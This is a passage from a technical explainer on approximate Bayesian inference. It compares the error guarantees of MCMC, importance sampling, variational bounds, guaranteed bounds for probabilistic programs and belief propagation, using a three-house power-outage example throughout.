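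Wolfer and Alquier (2026), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, use a less demanding definition of mixing, which makes the mixing time possible to estimate from a shorter run. They average the error over starting states, weighted by long-run probability, instead of taking the worst start. For the triangle, this average falls to 1/4 after about 7,800 updates. The length of the run needed to estimate the average-mixing time no longer depends on the rarest state, but it grows with the square of the number of states, so the run is still too long when there are 2ⁿ states. Wolfer and Alquier also prove finite-time bounds on the error of a run's averages in terms of the average-mixing time. The simplest bounds assume that the chain starts from its long-run distribution, which the Gibbs sampler on the triangle did not.

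### Explicit bounds, and samplers with the wrong limit

For some models, a user can compute a bound before starting the run. The best-known class consists of *strongly log-concave* distributions on continuous variables. The logarithm of such a density curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the logarithm of some normal density, so the density has one peak and no separate regions where a chain could get stuck.

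The *Langevin* method uses the slope of the log density to steer the chain uphill, and adds random noise:

new x = x + (h/2) × slope at x + √h × noise

Here h is the step size and the noise is a standard normal draw. Roberts and Rosenthal list this as a proposal rule for Metropolis-Hastings. The *unadjusted Langevin algorithm* skips the accept-or-reject step and makes every proposed move. This saves computation, especially with large datasets, where a program can also estimate the slope from a random subset of the data. But the chain no longer satisfies detailed balance with respect to the posterior, and its long-run distribution is slightly wrong.

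Both the speed and the error are easy to calculate when the target is a standard normal distribution. The slope is −x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − h/2 and adds noise of variance h. The distance between two copies that receive the same noise shrinks by a factor of 1 − h/2 at every step. The long-run variance is 1/(1 − h/4) instead of 1.

| Step size h | Steps to shrink the starting error 1,000-fold | Long-run variance | Long-run error (Wasserstein distance) |
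|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31 | 1.111 | 0.043 |
| 0.04 | 342 | 1.010 | 0.0040 |
| 0.004 | 3,451 | 1.001 | 0.0004 |

Reducing the long-run error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps. The same argument works for every strongly log-concave target. If the curvature of the log density lies between m and L in magnitude, and h is at most 4/(m + L), each step multiplies the distance between two copies run with the same noise by at most 1 − mh/2. For some models, a user can compute m and L. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, a normal prior on the coefficients gives m, and the table of predictors gives an upper bound on L.

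Martin and colleagues follow a convention that calls the frozen Gibbs sampler on the triangle "exact" but not unadjusted Langevin. Yet a user of unadjusted Langevin on a strongly log-concave posterior can state an error after 342 steps, while a user of the Gibbs sampler on the triangle cannot do so after 1,000. Langevin loses this advantage outside that class of posteriors, because a density with two distant peaks can trap its chain just as the two likely states trap the Gibbs sampler.

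### Exact draws after a random time

Propp and Wilson (1996), in *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics*, found a way to draw from exactly the right distribution in a finite run. Their method, *coupling from the past*, computes the current state of an imaginary chain that has been running forever.

The program goes back T steps and starts one copy of the chain in every possible state. All the copies use the same random numbers, so any two that meet stay together. If they have all merged into one state by the present, the endless chain must be in that state too, whatever state it was in T steps ago, so the program outputs that state and stops. If they have not merged, it starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the steps it has already simulated. Running forwards until all the copies merge would not work, because they may be more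 likely to merge in some states than in others.

A large model has too many states to start a copy in each one. But when the links only pull variables towards agreement, as they do in the triangle when w is above 1, the program needs to follow only the copies started from all-yes and all-no, because every other copy stays between them. *Introduction to the Propp-Wilson Method of Exact Sampling for the Ising Model* (Novotny, 1999) describes the method for the *Ising model*, a well-known physical model of this kind in which neighbouring magnets on a grid tend to point the same way.

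For the triangle at w = 100, the program looks back about 13,600 updates on average for each draw. It detects when it has run long enough, which no general diagnostic can do, but perfect sampling doesn't make a slow chain fast. Abandoning runs that take too long can bias the sample, because the time to merge can depend on the state the program returns.

### Unbiased estimates from two chains

Jacob and colleagues' method needs only two copies of the chain, so it can handle many more models. It produces an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that the estimate's expected value is exactly the posterior quantity.

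Let h be the quantity of interest, such as 1 if the first house has lost power and 0 otherwise. Its posterior average equals its average at some step k plus all the later changes, from step k to k + 1, from k + 1 to k + 2, and so on forever. A second copy Y has the same distribution as the first copy X at each step, so it can supply the earlier value in each change:

estimate = h(Xₖ) + [h(Xₖ₊₁) − h(Yₖ)] + [h(Xₖ₊₂) − h(Yₖ₊₁)] + …

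The program runs X one step ahead of Y and coordinates their random numbers so that they can meet. After that they move together, so every later bracket is zero and the infinite sum becomes finite. The proof requires the probability of a long meeting time to fall geometrically, but the user doesn't need to know the constants. Many computers can produce estimates in parallel, and the confidence interval becomes valid as the number of runs grows, even if each run is short.

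The triangle shows that an unbiased estimate can be far off after a limited number of runs. If both copies start at all-no and k = 0, then in nearly every run they meet at once and the estimate is 0. In about one run in 20,000, X crosses to all-yes while Y stays behind. Each step until they meet then adds 1 to the estimate, which averages about 13,600 in these runs. The average over all runs is 2/3, as unbiasedness guarantees, but about 95 per cent of batches of 1,000 runs contain no crossing and give an average of practically 0.

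Jacob and colleagues show the same problem in an experiment. Their target had two equal peaks, at −4 and +4, and they estimated the probability of a value above 3, which is 0.421. With small proposed moves and starting points close to 10, nearly all the pairs met around the peak at +4. A thousand runs gave a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.799 to 0.816. Another 9,000 runs gave an interval from −0.353 to 1.595, because a few pairs had split between the peaks and produced extreme estimates. With more widely spread starting points and much longer runs, the interval was 0.397 to 0.430.

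Meeting times can also be impractically long. On a 32 × 32 Ising model, the average meeting time for Gibbs sampling rose above a million sweeps of the grid as the links approached the strength at which the whole grid tends to align.

### How many draws does importance sampling need?

*Importance sampling* draws independent states from a simpler distribution, the *proposal*, instead of running a Markov chain. It weights each draw by its target probability divided by its proposal probability. If Z is unknown, the program divides each weight by the sum of the weights. The method converges as the number of draws grows, but the number needed depends on how well the proposal covers the target.

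Drawing uniformly from the eight states works well for the triangle at w = 100, where Gibbs sampling failed. A quarter of the draws land on all-yes or all-no, so a thousand draws estimate P(first = yes) as 2/3 with a standard error of about 0.03.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the method needs roughly exp(KL) draws, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposal, with the average taken under the target. For the triangle, that is about 4 draws. For fifty houses that nearly always share the same fate, with uniform draws over all 2⁵⁰ states, it is about 600 trillion.

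The word "roughly" covers a wide range. One of their examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, and exp(8.2) is about 3,700. Yet nearly half the target probability lies on 71 heads or more, which fair coins produce only once in about 62,000 draws, so 3,700 draws will usually miss that half. This is consistent with the theorem, which determines the logarithm of the sample size only up to the typical variation in the log weights. Here that variation is about 3.9 either way, so the required number of draws could be anywhere from about 80 to 180,000. With 1,000 tosses, exp(KL) is about 5 × 10³⁵, and even the low end of the range is impractical.

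*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this range with an exact condition for estimating the probability of a rare event. Over a sequence of ever harder problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 exactly when the weight of a typical outcome, drawn from the target given that the event occurs, becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. When the variation in the log weights has no upper limit, exp(KL) draws are not enough, and the logarithm of the sample size must exceed the KL divergence by much more than that variation.

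A user can seldom check this, because the KL divergence depends on the target, which the user doesn't know. Users commonly estimate the variance from the draws instead, and stop when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance, a run will probably pass this test by some fixed sample size, however hard the problem is. Their bound on that size is enormous, but in the coin example the same failure occurs within a million draws. The estimated error is small because the draws that would reveal the problem haven't appeared yet.

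They suggest measuring the average share of the total weight that falls on the heaviest draw. In the coin example, this share correctly stays high for small samples. But they give a case where this test fails. The proposal is uniform over N outcomes, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until a draw hits that outcome, all the weights are equal, so the heaviest has only a tiny share. With N equal to a million, a sample of 10,000 will usually pass the test and miss half the distribution.

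## What does a bound promise, and about which quantity?

A Markov chain converges to the right answer, but the user seldom knows how far off it is when it stops. Variational inference computes a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence, and that bound holds at every point in the run. But most users want a probability, a mean or a standard deviation rather than the evidence, and the bound only weakly limits the error in those.

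### Where the bound comes from

Let q be any distribution over the unknowns that is easy to compute with. The *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, is

ELBO(q) = average under q of [log p(θ, y) − log q(θ)]

The joint probability p(θ, y) equals p(θ | y) p(y), the posterior times the evidence. Since log p(y) is the same for every θ, it comes out of the average, and the rest is a KL divergence:

ELBO(q) = log p(y) − KL(q‖posterior)

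A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is at most log p(y), however bad q is. Because log p(y) is fixed, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. A program can therefore move q towards the posterior without knowing the posterior.

Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, describe the KL divergence as the bound's slack. The user can compute the ELBO but not the slack, because the slack depends on log p(y), which takes too much computation to evaluate. Two approximations are easy to compare, since an ELBO that is 0.5 nats higher means a KL divergence that is 0.5 nats lower, but both may still be far from the posterior.

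For many models, a program can only estimate the ELBO from random draws, so the number it prints may be slightly above the true bound. The triangle of houses is small enough that a program can compute its ELBO exactly.

### The triangle with independent houses

The most common family for q treats all the variables as independent, which is known as the *mean-field* approximation. On the triangle, q then consists of three numbers, a, b and c, which are the probabilities that each house has lost power. The ELBO is

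ln w × (expected number of equal pairs) + a ln 2 + entropy of q

With b and c held fixed, the best a satisfies

a / (1 − a) = 2 × w^((2b − 1) + (2c − 1))

The rules for b and c have the same form but lack the factor of 2. The program applies the three rules in turn until the numbers stop changing. At w = 3 they settle at a = 0.896 and b = c = 0.832.

| Quantity at w = 3 | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
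| P(first = yes) | 0.667 | 0.896 |
| P(second = yes) | 0.611 | 0.832 |
| P(second = third) | 0.833 | 0.720 |
| ln Z | 4.682 | at least 4.328 |

The last row is correct because Z is 108, which is above the lower bound of 75.8. The other rows are wrong, and further optimisation won't fix them because this is already the best independent q. The approximation is overconfident because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. The phone call raises the probability of yes for the first house, which raises it for the other two, and those increases then raise it further for the first house as though they were new evidence.

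At w = 100 there are two local optima, and the starting point determines which one the program finds. If it starts with b = c = 0.5 and updates the first house first, it ends with P(first = yes) = 0.99995, but if it starts with b = c = 0.4, it ends with 0.0002. The ELBOs are 14.509 and 13.816, and the true ln Z is 14.914, so the gaps are about ln 1.5 and ln 3. A user who tries both starts and correctly chooses the result with the higher ELBO will still report a probability of 0.99995 for an event whose true probability is 2/3.

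This follows from the direction of the divergence. KL(q‖p) averages under q, so it penalises an approximation heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for missing a whole region. An independent q that covered both all-yes and all-no would put much of its probability on improbable mixed states, so the optimum covers only one of the two. A mixture of the two optima, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, would close nearly all of the gap. But the entropy of a mixture is harder to compute, and in a large model nobody knows how many components the mixture needs.

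Minimising the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), would give an independent q with exactly the right marginals. But this minimisation requires averages under the posterior, which the user was trying to compute.

### Exact means and shrunken variances

The same approximation does better on the means when the posterior is normal. Suppose two quantities have a normal posterior in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The best independent normal q has exactly the right means, but its variances are 1 − ρ² instead of 1. A variance of 1 − ρ² is what each quantity would have if the other were known.

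With ρ = 0.9, q has a variance of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.436. An interval with 95 per cent probability under q has only about 61 per cent under the posterior. The best guess from q is exactly right, but its error bars are too narrow. The KL divergence of 0.83 nats doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

### How bad can the answer be when the divergence is small?

If the KL divergence between q and the posterior is small, the probabilities they assign to any event are close, differing by at most √(KL/2). *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2018) applies this bound to intervals. On the triangle at w = 3, where KL is 0.354, the bound is 0.42, and the actual error for the first house is 0.229.

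The guarantee is weak unless the KL divergence is tiny. It ensures that every probability is accurate to within 0.01 only if the divergence is at most 0.0002, and it ensures nothing if the divergence is 2 or more. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) note in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that divergences in practice can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

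Means and variances have no such guarantee, because a region of small probability can contain very large values. The 2020 paper proves that, even for distributions of a single variable with one peak,

- KL(q‖p) can stay below 0.9 while the error in the mean is any number of posterior standard deviations,
- it can stay below 0.3 while the error in the mean is any number of q's own standard deviations,
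- it can stay below 0.12 while the posterior variance is any number of times larger than q's.

For the errors in the mean, the proof uses the fact that stretching the scale of measurement doesn't change the KL divergence. Let E be an exponential random variable with mean 1. Suppose the posterior is the distribution of E and the approximation is the distribution of E². Squaring both variables, and then squaring again, gives the following.

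| Posterior | Approximation | KL | Posterior mean | Approximate mean | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E² | 0.88 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| E² | E⁴ | 0.88 | 2 | 24 | 4.9 |
| E⁴ | E⁸ | 0.88 | 24 | 40,320 | 202 |

The variance example is less exotic. It approximates a t-distributed posterior with a standard normal, which looks similar but has lighter tails. With 2.01 degrees of freedom, the posterior's variance is 201, and it grows without limit as the degrees of freedom fall toward 2.

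Normal distributions can also disagree badly, even though they lack heavy tails. The 2018 paper gives two normals with a divergence of 5 nats whose means are 148 of q's standard deviations apart. The posterior's standard deviation is also about 148 times q's, so q's mean is off by only about one posterior standard deviation. The more serious error is that q's error bars are about 148 times too narrow.

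When the approximate and exact posteriors are both normal and the KL divergence between them is very small, their means and variances are close. Burt and colleagues prove this for *Gaussian process regression*, which fits an unknown function using a prior under which its values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. If the KL divergence is 0.005, the predicted mean at every point is within 0.1 posterior standard deviations of the exact mean, and the variance is within about 17 per cent of the exact variance.

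They also show that such a small divergence is achievable. Exact regression on N data points takes time proportional to N³. The variational method summarises the data by the function's values at M chosen points. For a popular smooth prior and normally distributed inputs, M needs to grow only as a power of log N, so the total time is nearly proportional to N. Few other models have a theorem of this kind.

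### From two bounds on the evidence to an error bound

Huggins and colleagues' repair begins with an upper bound on the evidence. (Message passing and, on simulated data, sampling can also supply one.) Instead of averaging a logarithm, it averages a square:

CUBO(q) = ½ log( average under q of [p(θ, y) / q(θ)]² )

The ratio itself averages to p(y), and the square root of an average square is never less than the average, so the CUBO is at least log p(y). On the triangle at w = 3, even a uniform q gives an upper bound of 173.9 for Z. Together with the mean-field ELBO, this shows that Z lies between 75.8 and 173.9.

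Now let D be 2 × (CUBO − ELBO), where the two terms may come from different approximations. D is an upper limit on a divergence that, unlike the usual objective, becomes large when q misses part of the posterior. It still has no units, so Huggins and colleagues multiply by a measure of how widely q is spread:

Wasserstein distance ≤ C × (eᴰ − 1)^(1/4)

Here C is twice the fourth root of q's average fourth-power distance from its centre. The bound is on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the average squared distance that probability is moved. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and so do the standard deviations of each variable. In the examples where the means or variances were wrong, either C or D grows with the error, so the new bound can't stay small.

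The bound requires the approximation to have finite fourth moments and tails heavy enough for the average of the squared ratio to be finite. Huggins and colleagues recommend using a t-distribution with 40 degrees of freedom instead of the usual normal q.

The bound is also loose, mostly because of the fourth root. If q is a standard normal and the posterior is the same curve shifted by 0.1, the divergence is 0.01, and the formula allows an error of 0.83. The paper's two case studies show the same pattern: a small regression and a standard example that estimates the effect of a treatment in eight schools.

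| Approximation | Proven bound | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Scale of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, original form | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Eight schools, rewritten model | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| Regression, independent q | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Regression, correlated q | 0.39 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.93 |

The bound ranks the approximations sensibly within each problem. But a user learns little about the accuracy of the means from an error limit of 15 on a scale of 9.7, when the means are correct to 0.14.

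A more serious weakness is that a program has to estimate the CUBO from draws of q. On the triangle at w = 100, suppose q is stuck at the optimum near all-no. The true CUBO is then about 28, far above the ELBO of 13.8, and the gap would be a clear warning. But nearly all of that 28 comes from the all-yes state, which q produces about once in 500 billion draws. In a sample of a thousand draws, the ratios are practically equal, so the estimated CUBO is also 13.8 and the estimated error is close to zero.

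The recommended workflow checks how unevenly the ratios are distributed, but that check would find nothing here. The workflow also maximises the ELBO in a separate run. If that run happens to find the other optimum, its ELBO of 14.5 exceeds the supposed upper bound and exposes the mistake. Otherwise the mistake goes unnoticed, as it can with importance sampling.

### When symmetry makes part of the answer exact

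The exact means of the correlated normal follow from a general result. In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul (2025) prove that variational inference finds the exact mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point μ (p(μ + z) = p(μ − z)), the approximation has the same kind of symmetry about its own centre, and the log posterior is concave.

The proof looks at how the divergence changes as q's centre moves. When the centre is at μ, this rate of change is an average of the slope of log p. The slope at μ + z is the opposite of the slope at μ − z, and q gives both points the same weight, so the slopes cancel and the rate is zero. Concavity then ensures that every other centre gives a larger divergence. The proof doesn't require q to resemble the posterior closely. In one example, an independent normal q recovers the exact mean of a heavy-tailed posterior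 whose two variables have correlation 0.9.

If the posterior's contours are ellipses, and q's contours can be any ellipses, the optimum also recovers every correlation, but not the variances. Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference*, point out that symmetry determines the covariance matrix only up to an unknown factor, which may be arbitrarily small or large. In the elliptical case, the paper replaces concavity with the weaker requirement of a single peak. It also covers posteriors that are symmetric in only some of their variables. Such posteriors are common in hierarchical models, where one unknown controls the spread of many others.

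Whether the best approximation is unique matters a great deal. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk, 2026) proves that if a transformation leaves the posterior unchanged and maps every member of the family to another member, it also leaves the best q unchanged, provided that q is unique. Any summary that the symmetry determines is then correct.

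The triangle shows what happens otherwise. Without the phone call, swapping yes and no everywhere leaves the model unchanged, so each house has lost power with probability exactly 1/2. For w below about 2.72, mean-field inference has one optimum and gives 1/2. At w = 3 it has two equally good optima, one giving every house a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, and both are wrong. The theorem doesn't apply here because swapping yes and no turns each optimum into the other.

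Users also have to know that their posterior is symmetric, and real posteriors are seldom exactly symmetric. Margossian and Saul tried a logistic regression with different amounts of data. The variational mean was accurate with no data, when the posterior equals the symmetric prior, and with 128 observations, when the posterior is nearly symmetric. It was inaccurate with 4 observations, when the posterior was lopsided.

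### What more data can fix

Another group of theorems relies on the fact that posteriors tend to be nearly normal when datasets are large. Marks and colleagues list several, including a 2019 result by Wang and Blei that variational estimates are *consistent* under conditions similar to those for exact Bayesian inference. Consistent estimates converge to the true parameter values as the amount of data grows. Later work also shows how fast this happens. *Consistency of variational inference for Besov priors in non-linear inverse problems* (2025) shows that in certain problems of inferring a cause from indirect measurements, the variational posterior converges to the truth as fast as the exact one, up to a logarithmic factor.

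Consistency does not guarantee accurate intervals. In the example with correlation 0.9, suppose more data make the posterior narrower without changing the correlation. The exact posterior and its approximation both shrink onto the truth, so the approximation is consistent. But its 95 per cent interval contains only 61 per cent of the posterior probability, however many observations there are.

The mean-field approximation does not shrink the variance in every model. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, the approximation gets both the mean and the variance of each coefficient right in the limit. The shrinkage depends on how strong the correlations are, as the formula 1 − ρ² suggests.

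None of these limits gives the size of the error for a user's particular dataset. Such a figure is now available for the *Laplace approximation*, an older method that finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. For a coin that lands heads 7 times in 10, with a uniform prior on its bias, the exact posterior mean is 0.667 and the Laplace mean is 0.700, about a quarter of a standard deviation too high. With 700 heads in 1,000, the error is about 3 per cent of a standard deviation.

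Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How Good Is Your Laplace Approximation of the Bayesian Posterior?*, derive bounds on the errors in the mean and the covariance that a user can compute from the data. The bounds require a single highest peak, a limit on how fast the curvature changes near it, and a proof that all points away from the peak are clearly lower. They don't require knowing the true parameter, and they hold even if the log posterior isn't concave or the model is wrong. For logistic regression, a user can work out the constants. For a model with many separated peaks, the proof may be as hard as the original problem. Kasprzak and colleagues say that comparable bounds are not available for variational inference, except when q is a normal distribution with freely chosen correlations.

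Errors can also accumulate when a program uses each approximate posterior as the prior for the next batch of data. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) bounds the final error by a weighted sum of the errors made at each step. This shows that the process is stable, but the bound generally cannot be computed in practice.

### Bounding the probability itself

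A user who wants P(first = yes) would be better served by two numbers that are certain to enclose it. Lower bounds on the evidence can't supply them alone, because a probability is a ratio. Let L and U be lower and upper bounds on the total weight of the states where the event happens, and L′ and U′ the same for the states where it doesn't. The probability then lies between

L / (L + U′) and U / (U + L′).

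Suppose a program has computed only the weights of all-yes (54) and all-no (27) on the triangle at w = 3. Every other state has just one equal pair, so its weight is at most 2 × 3 = 6. Three of these states have first = yes and three have first = no, so the total weight for yes is between 54 and 72, the total for no is between 27 and 45, and P(first = yes) is between 0.545 and 0.727. This interval is wide, but it rules out the mean-field answer of 0.896. At w = 100, the same argument gives an interval of 0.6665 to 0.6668.

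Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, automate this reasoning for *probabilistic programs*. Such a program expresses a model as code that draws random numbers and weights each run by how well it fits the data. Their tool, GuBPI, runs the code on intervals instead of single numbers.

Suppose a coin's bias x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the coin has landed heads once, and we want the probability that x exceeds 0.5. The weight of a run is x. We can split the range into four intervals of width 0.25. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the weight is at least 0.5 and at most 0.75, so that interval contributes between 0.125 and 0.1875. Adding up the intervals gives 0.3125 to 0.4375 for x above 0.5 and 0.0625 to 0.1875 for x below 0.5, so the probability is between 0.625 and 0.875. With 100 intervals, it is between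 0.745 and 0.755. The exact answer is 0.75.

Beutner and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that the true value never falls outside the bounds. Under mild conditions it is also complete, meaning that finer splitting brings the bounds as close together as desired. If a program can call itself any number of times, GuBPI follows each path to a chosen depth. It then replaces the rest of the path with two intervals, one containing every value the path could return and the other containing every possible weight.

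### The lost pedestrian

The main test case is a pedestrian lost on a long road, somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home, and a step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, give or take 0.1. The task is to infer the starting point. A run can involve any number of random draws, and the average length of a run is infinite.

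Beutner and colleagues got clearly different histograms from two standard methods, importance sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (an MCMC method that uses the slope of the log density to make long moves). The histograms alone did not show which was wrong. After 84 minutes, GuBPI produced bounds that showed the error was in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results, which fell outside them, while the importance sampling results fell within.

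Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, later traced the failure to an undocumented assumption. The implementation in Pyro, a widely used system, seems to assume that every run draws the same number of random values. The chain was therefore incorrect, and the usual advice to run it for longer would not have helped.

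The computation required rises steeply with the number of random draws. If each draw needs 100 intervals, ten draws need 10²⁰ boxes. GuBPI took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional model with two separate peaks and 4 hours on the two-dimensional version. Programs with many branches cause similar trouble because the tool follows every path. Given the hardness results for approximation, no sound method can avoid such heavy computation on every model. Beutner and colleagues mainly recommend GuBPI for testing inference software on small examples, and for programs where someone needs a guaranteed answer.

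### Loops without following every path

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, bound the expected final weight without following the paths one by one. They look for a polynomial h of the program's variables that is an upper bound on the expected final weight from any point in a loop. The polynomial is a valid bound for the whole loop if the expected value of h after one more pass, including the final weight when the loop ends, never exceeds h before that pass. A similar condition gives lower bounds. The method took two-thirds of GuBPI's time on the pedestrian example and was up to 15 times faster on others.

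Zaiser and colleagues treat programs whose variables are whole numbers. In one of their examples, someone throws a die until it shows a 6. Given that every throw was even, the average number of throws is 1.5, rather than the 3 most people say, because long sequences are unlikely to be all even.

Their simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of passes and adds up the probability that remains. After five throws, the chance that the loop is still running without an odd number is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004. Taking all of that remainder into account, the method bounds the probability of a single throw between 0.659 and 0.669, and the true value is 2/3. But the method gives no upper limit on the average number of throws, because the remaining 0.004 could belong to sequences of any length.

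One way to bound an average is to search for an upper bound that falls by a constant factor with each additional throw. Because this bound covers the whole infinite tail, it also limits the average. Such a bound exists only if the chance of a long run falls off exponentially, which excludes programs with infinite average running time.

Later research has extended both the exact methods and the range of questions. Geißler and Winkler (2025), in *Probabilistic Programming Meets Automata Theory*, compute exact posteriors for a restricted class of discrete programs by translating them into weighted automata, finite machines that attach a number to each path. These automata can represent some distributions over infinitely many values. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) bounds the posterior probability of statements about a program's whole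 run, such as whether it ever reaches an unsafe state, and produces a proof certificate for the bound.

Even a proven bound depends on the software that computes it. On one benchmark, an earlier tool bounded a probability between 0.5515 and 0.5632, while GuBPI bounded it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million draws matched GuBPI's result. Wang and colleagues warn that rounding errors in their numerical solvers could make their own bounds unsound. Zaiser and colleagues also use a numerical solver to find candidate bounds, but they check each candidate in exact fractions, so a rounding error can make them lose a bound but cannot produce a false one.

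## What is a fixed point of message passing an answer to?

Sound bounds can take hours to compute even for a small model. Belief propagation is much faster, because the time per round grows only in proportion to the number of links. The numbers it settles on are a *fixed point*, meaning that the update rule leaves them unchanged. They are the exact marginals on some models, but on most they solve a different problem, and how close that solution is to the marginals depends on the model.

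### The update rule, and why trees are easy

Each link has a *message* in each direction. A message is a small table with one number for every value of the variable it points to. The program computes the message from variable i to variable j as

message(xⱼ) = sum over xᵢ of [own weight of xᵢ × pair weight of (xᵢ, xⱼ) × all messages into i except the one from j]

To estimate the marginal of i, the algorithm multiplies i's own weight by all the messages into i and scales the result to add up to one. Researchers call this estimate a *belief*.

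If we cut the link between the second and third houses, the triangle becomes a chain, which is a simple kind of tree. At w = 3, the message from the third house to the first is 3 + 1 = 4 for both values. The message from the first to the second is then

- for yes: 2·3·4 + 1·1·4 = 28
- for no: 2·1·4 + 1·3·4 = 20

This gives P(second = yes) = 28/48 = 0.583, the exact answer for the chain. Variable elimination would build the same tables. Cutting any link of a tree splits it into two separate parts, so a message can hold the total weight of everything on the sender's side of the link, and nothing enters the product twice.

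### Double counting on the triangle

With the third link restored, every message depends on itself through the other two houses. Suppose all messages start out even, and the program recomputes them all at once in each round. At w = 3, the belief that the first house has lost power is exactly right (0.667) for two rounds, rises to 0.703 in the third, and soon settles at 0.707. By the third round, the effect of the phone call has travelled around the loop in both directions, and the program counts it again, as mean-field inference does.

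The fixed point is the exact answer for a different street, an endless row of houses with a phone call from every third one. At w = 3 the extra calls make little difference, because a house's influence halves with each link. At w = 100 that influence falls by only 2 per cent per link, so the belief settles at 0.998.

| Quantity | Exact | Mean-field | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(first = yes), w = 3 | 0.667 | 0.896 | 0.707 |
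| P(second = yes), w = 3 | 0.611 | 0.832 | 0.638 |
| P(second = third), w = 3 | 0.833 | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| P(first = yes), w = 100 | 0.667 | 0.99995 or 0.0002 | 0.998 |

For a model with a single loop, the error has an exact formula, which Weiss (2000) derived in *Correctness of local probability propagation in graphical models with loops*. Near the fixed point, each full turn round the loop multiplies the remaining change in the messages by some factor s. If b is the belief of a yes/no variable on the loop, the true probability is

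(b + s(1 − b)) / (1 + s)

On the triangle, s is 0.108 at w = 3 and 0.499 at w = 100, and the formula recovers the true probability of 0.667 from b = 0.707 and b = 0.998 respectively. Slow convergence therefore indicates a large error. The formula also implies that b and the true probability are always on the same side of one half, so b correctly identifies the more likely value. No comparably simple formula exists for models with many loops.

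### The problem that a fixed point solves

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, identified the problem that belief propagation solves on any graph. Like the ELBO, it involves a quantity that approximates ln Z:

Bethe value = expected log weight + entropies of the single variables − mutual information of the linked pairs

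The *mutual information* of a pair of variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Physicists reverse the sign and call the result the *Bethe free energy*, after Hans Bethe, who used the approximation for magnets in 1935.

Maximising the expected log weight plus the true entropy over all joint distributions would give exactly ln Z, but a joint distribution has exponentially many entries. The Bethe version instead uses one belief for each variable and one for each linked pair, and replaces the true entropy with a formula that is correct on trees. Each pair's belief must agree with the beliefs of its two variables, but the beliefs don't have to come from a joint distribution.

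If no weight is zero, the fixed points of belief propagation are exactly the stationary points of the Bethe free energy under these local constraints. A stationary point, such as a minimum or a saddle point, is one where small permitted changes leave the free energy the same to first order. Yedidia and colleagues also proved that at least one fixed point exists, though belief propagation may never reach one.

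Beliefs can agree locally even when no joint distribution could produce them all. Yedidia and colleagues give an example with three yes/no variables, in which two links favour agreement by 4 to 1 and the third favours disagreement by 4 to 1. Belief propagation gives a probability of 0.8 that the first variable agrees with the second, 0.8 that the first agrees with the third, and 0.8 that the second and third differ. No joint distribution has these probabilities, because the second and third can differ only if one of them differs from the first, which has probability at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Under the true distribution, each of the three probabilities is 0.653.

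The entropy formula explains the failure at w = 100. When the houses nearly always have the same outcome, the mutual information of each pair almost equals the entropy of one house. The formula subtracts the three mutual informations from the three single-house entropies, which leaves almost nothing. It therefore assigns almost no entropy even to uncertain beliefs, so the best belief is close to certainty.

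The Bethe estimate of Z is too low on the triangle at w = 3, where it is 97.5 and the true value is 108. It is too high on the example with the disagreeing link, where it is 125 and the true value is 98. So the Bethe value is not a bound in general, as Heskes notes in *Stable Fixed Points of Loopy Belief Propagation Are Minima of the Bethe Free Energy*.

### Several fixed points, or none that the program can reach

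If four houses have a link between every pair and there is no phone call, each has lost power with probability 1/2 by symmetry. Messages that favor neither state are a fixed point for every w and give the correct probability. Above w = 3, however, this fixed point is unstable, so the slightest disturbance drives the messages away from it, and two stable fixed points appear. At w = 3.5, one gives every house a probability of 8/9 of having lost power, and the other gives 1/9.

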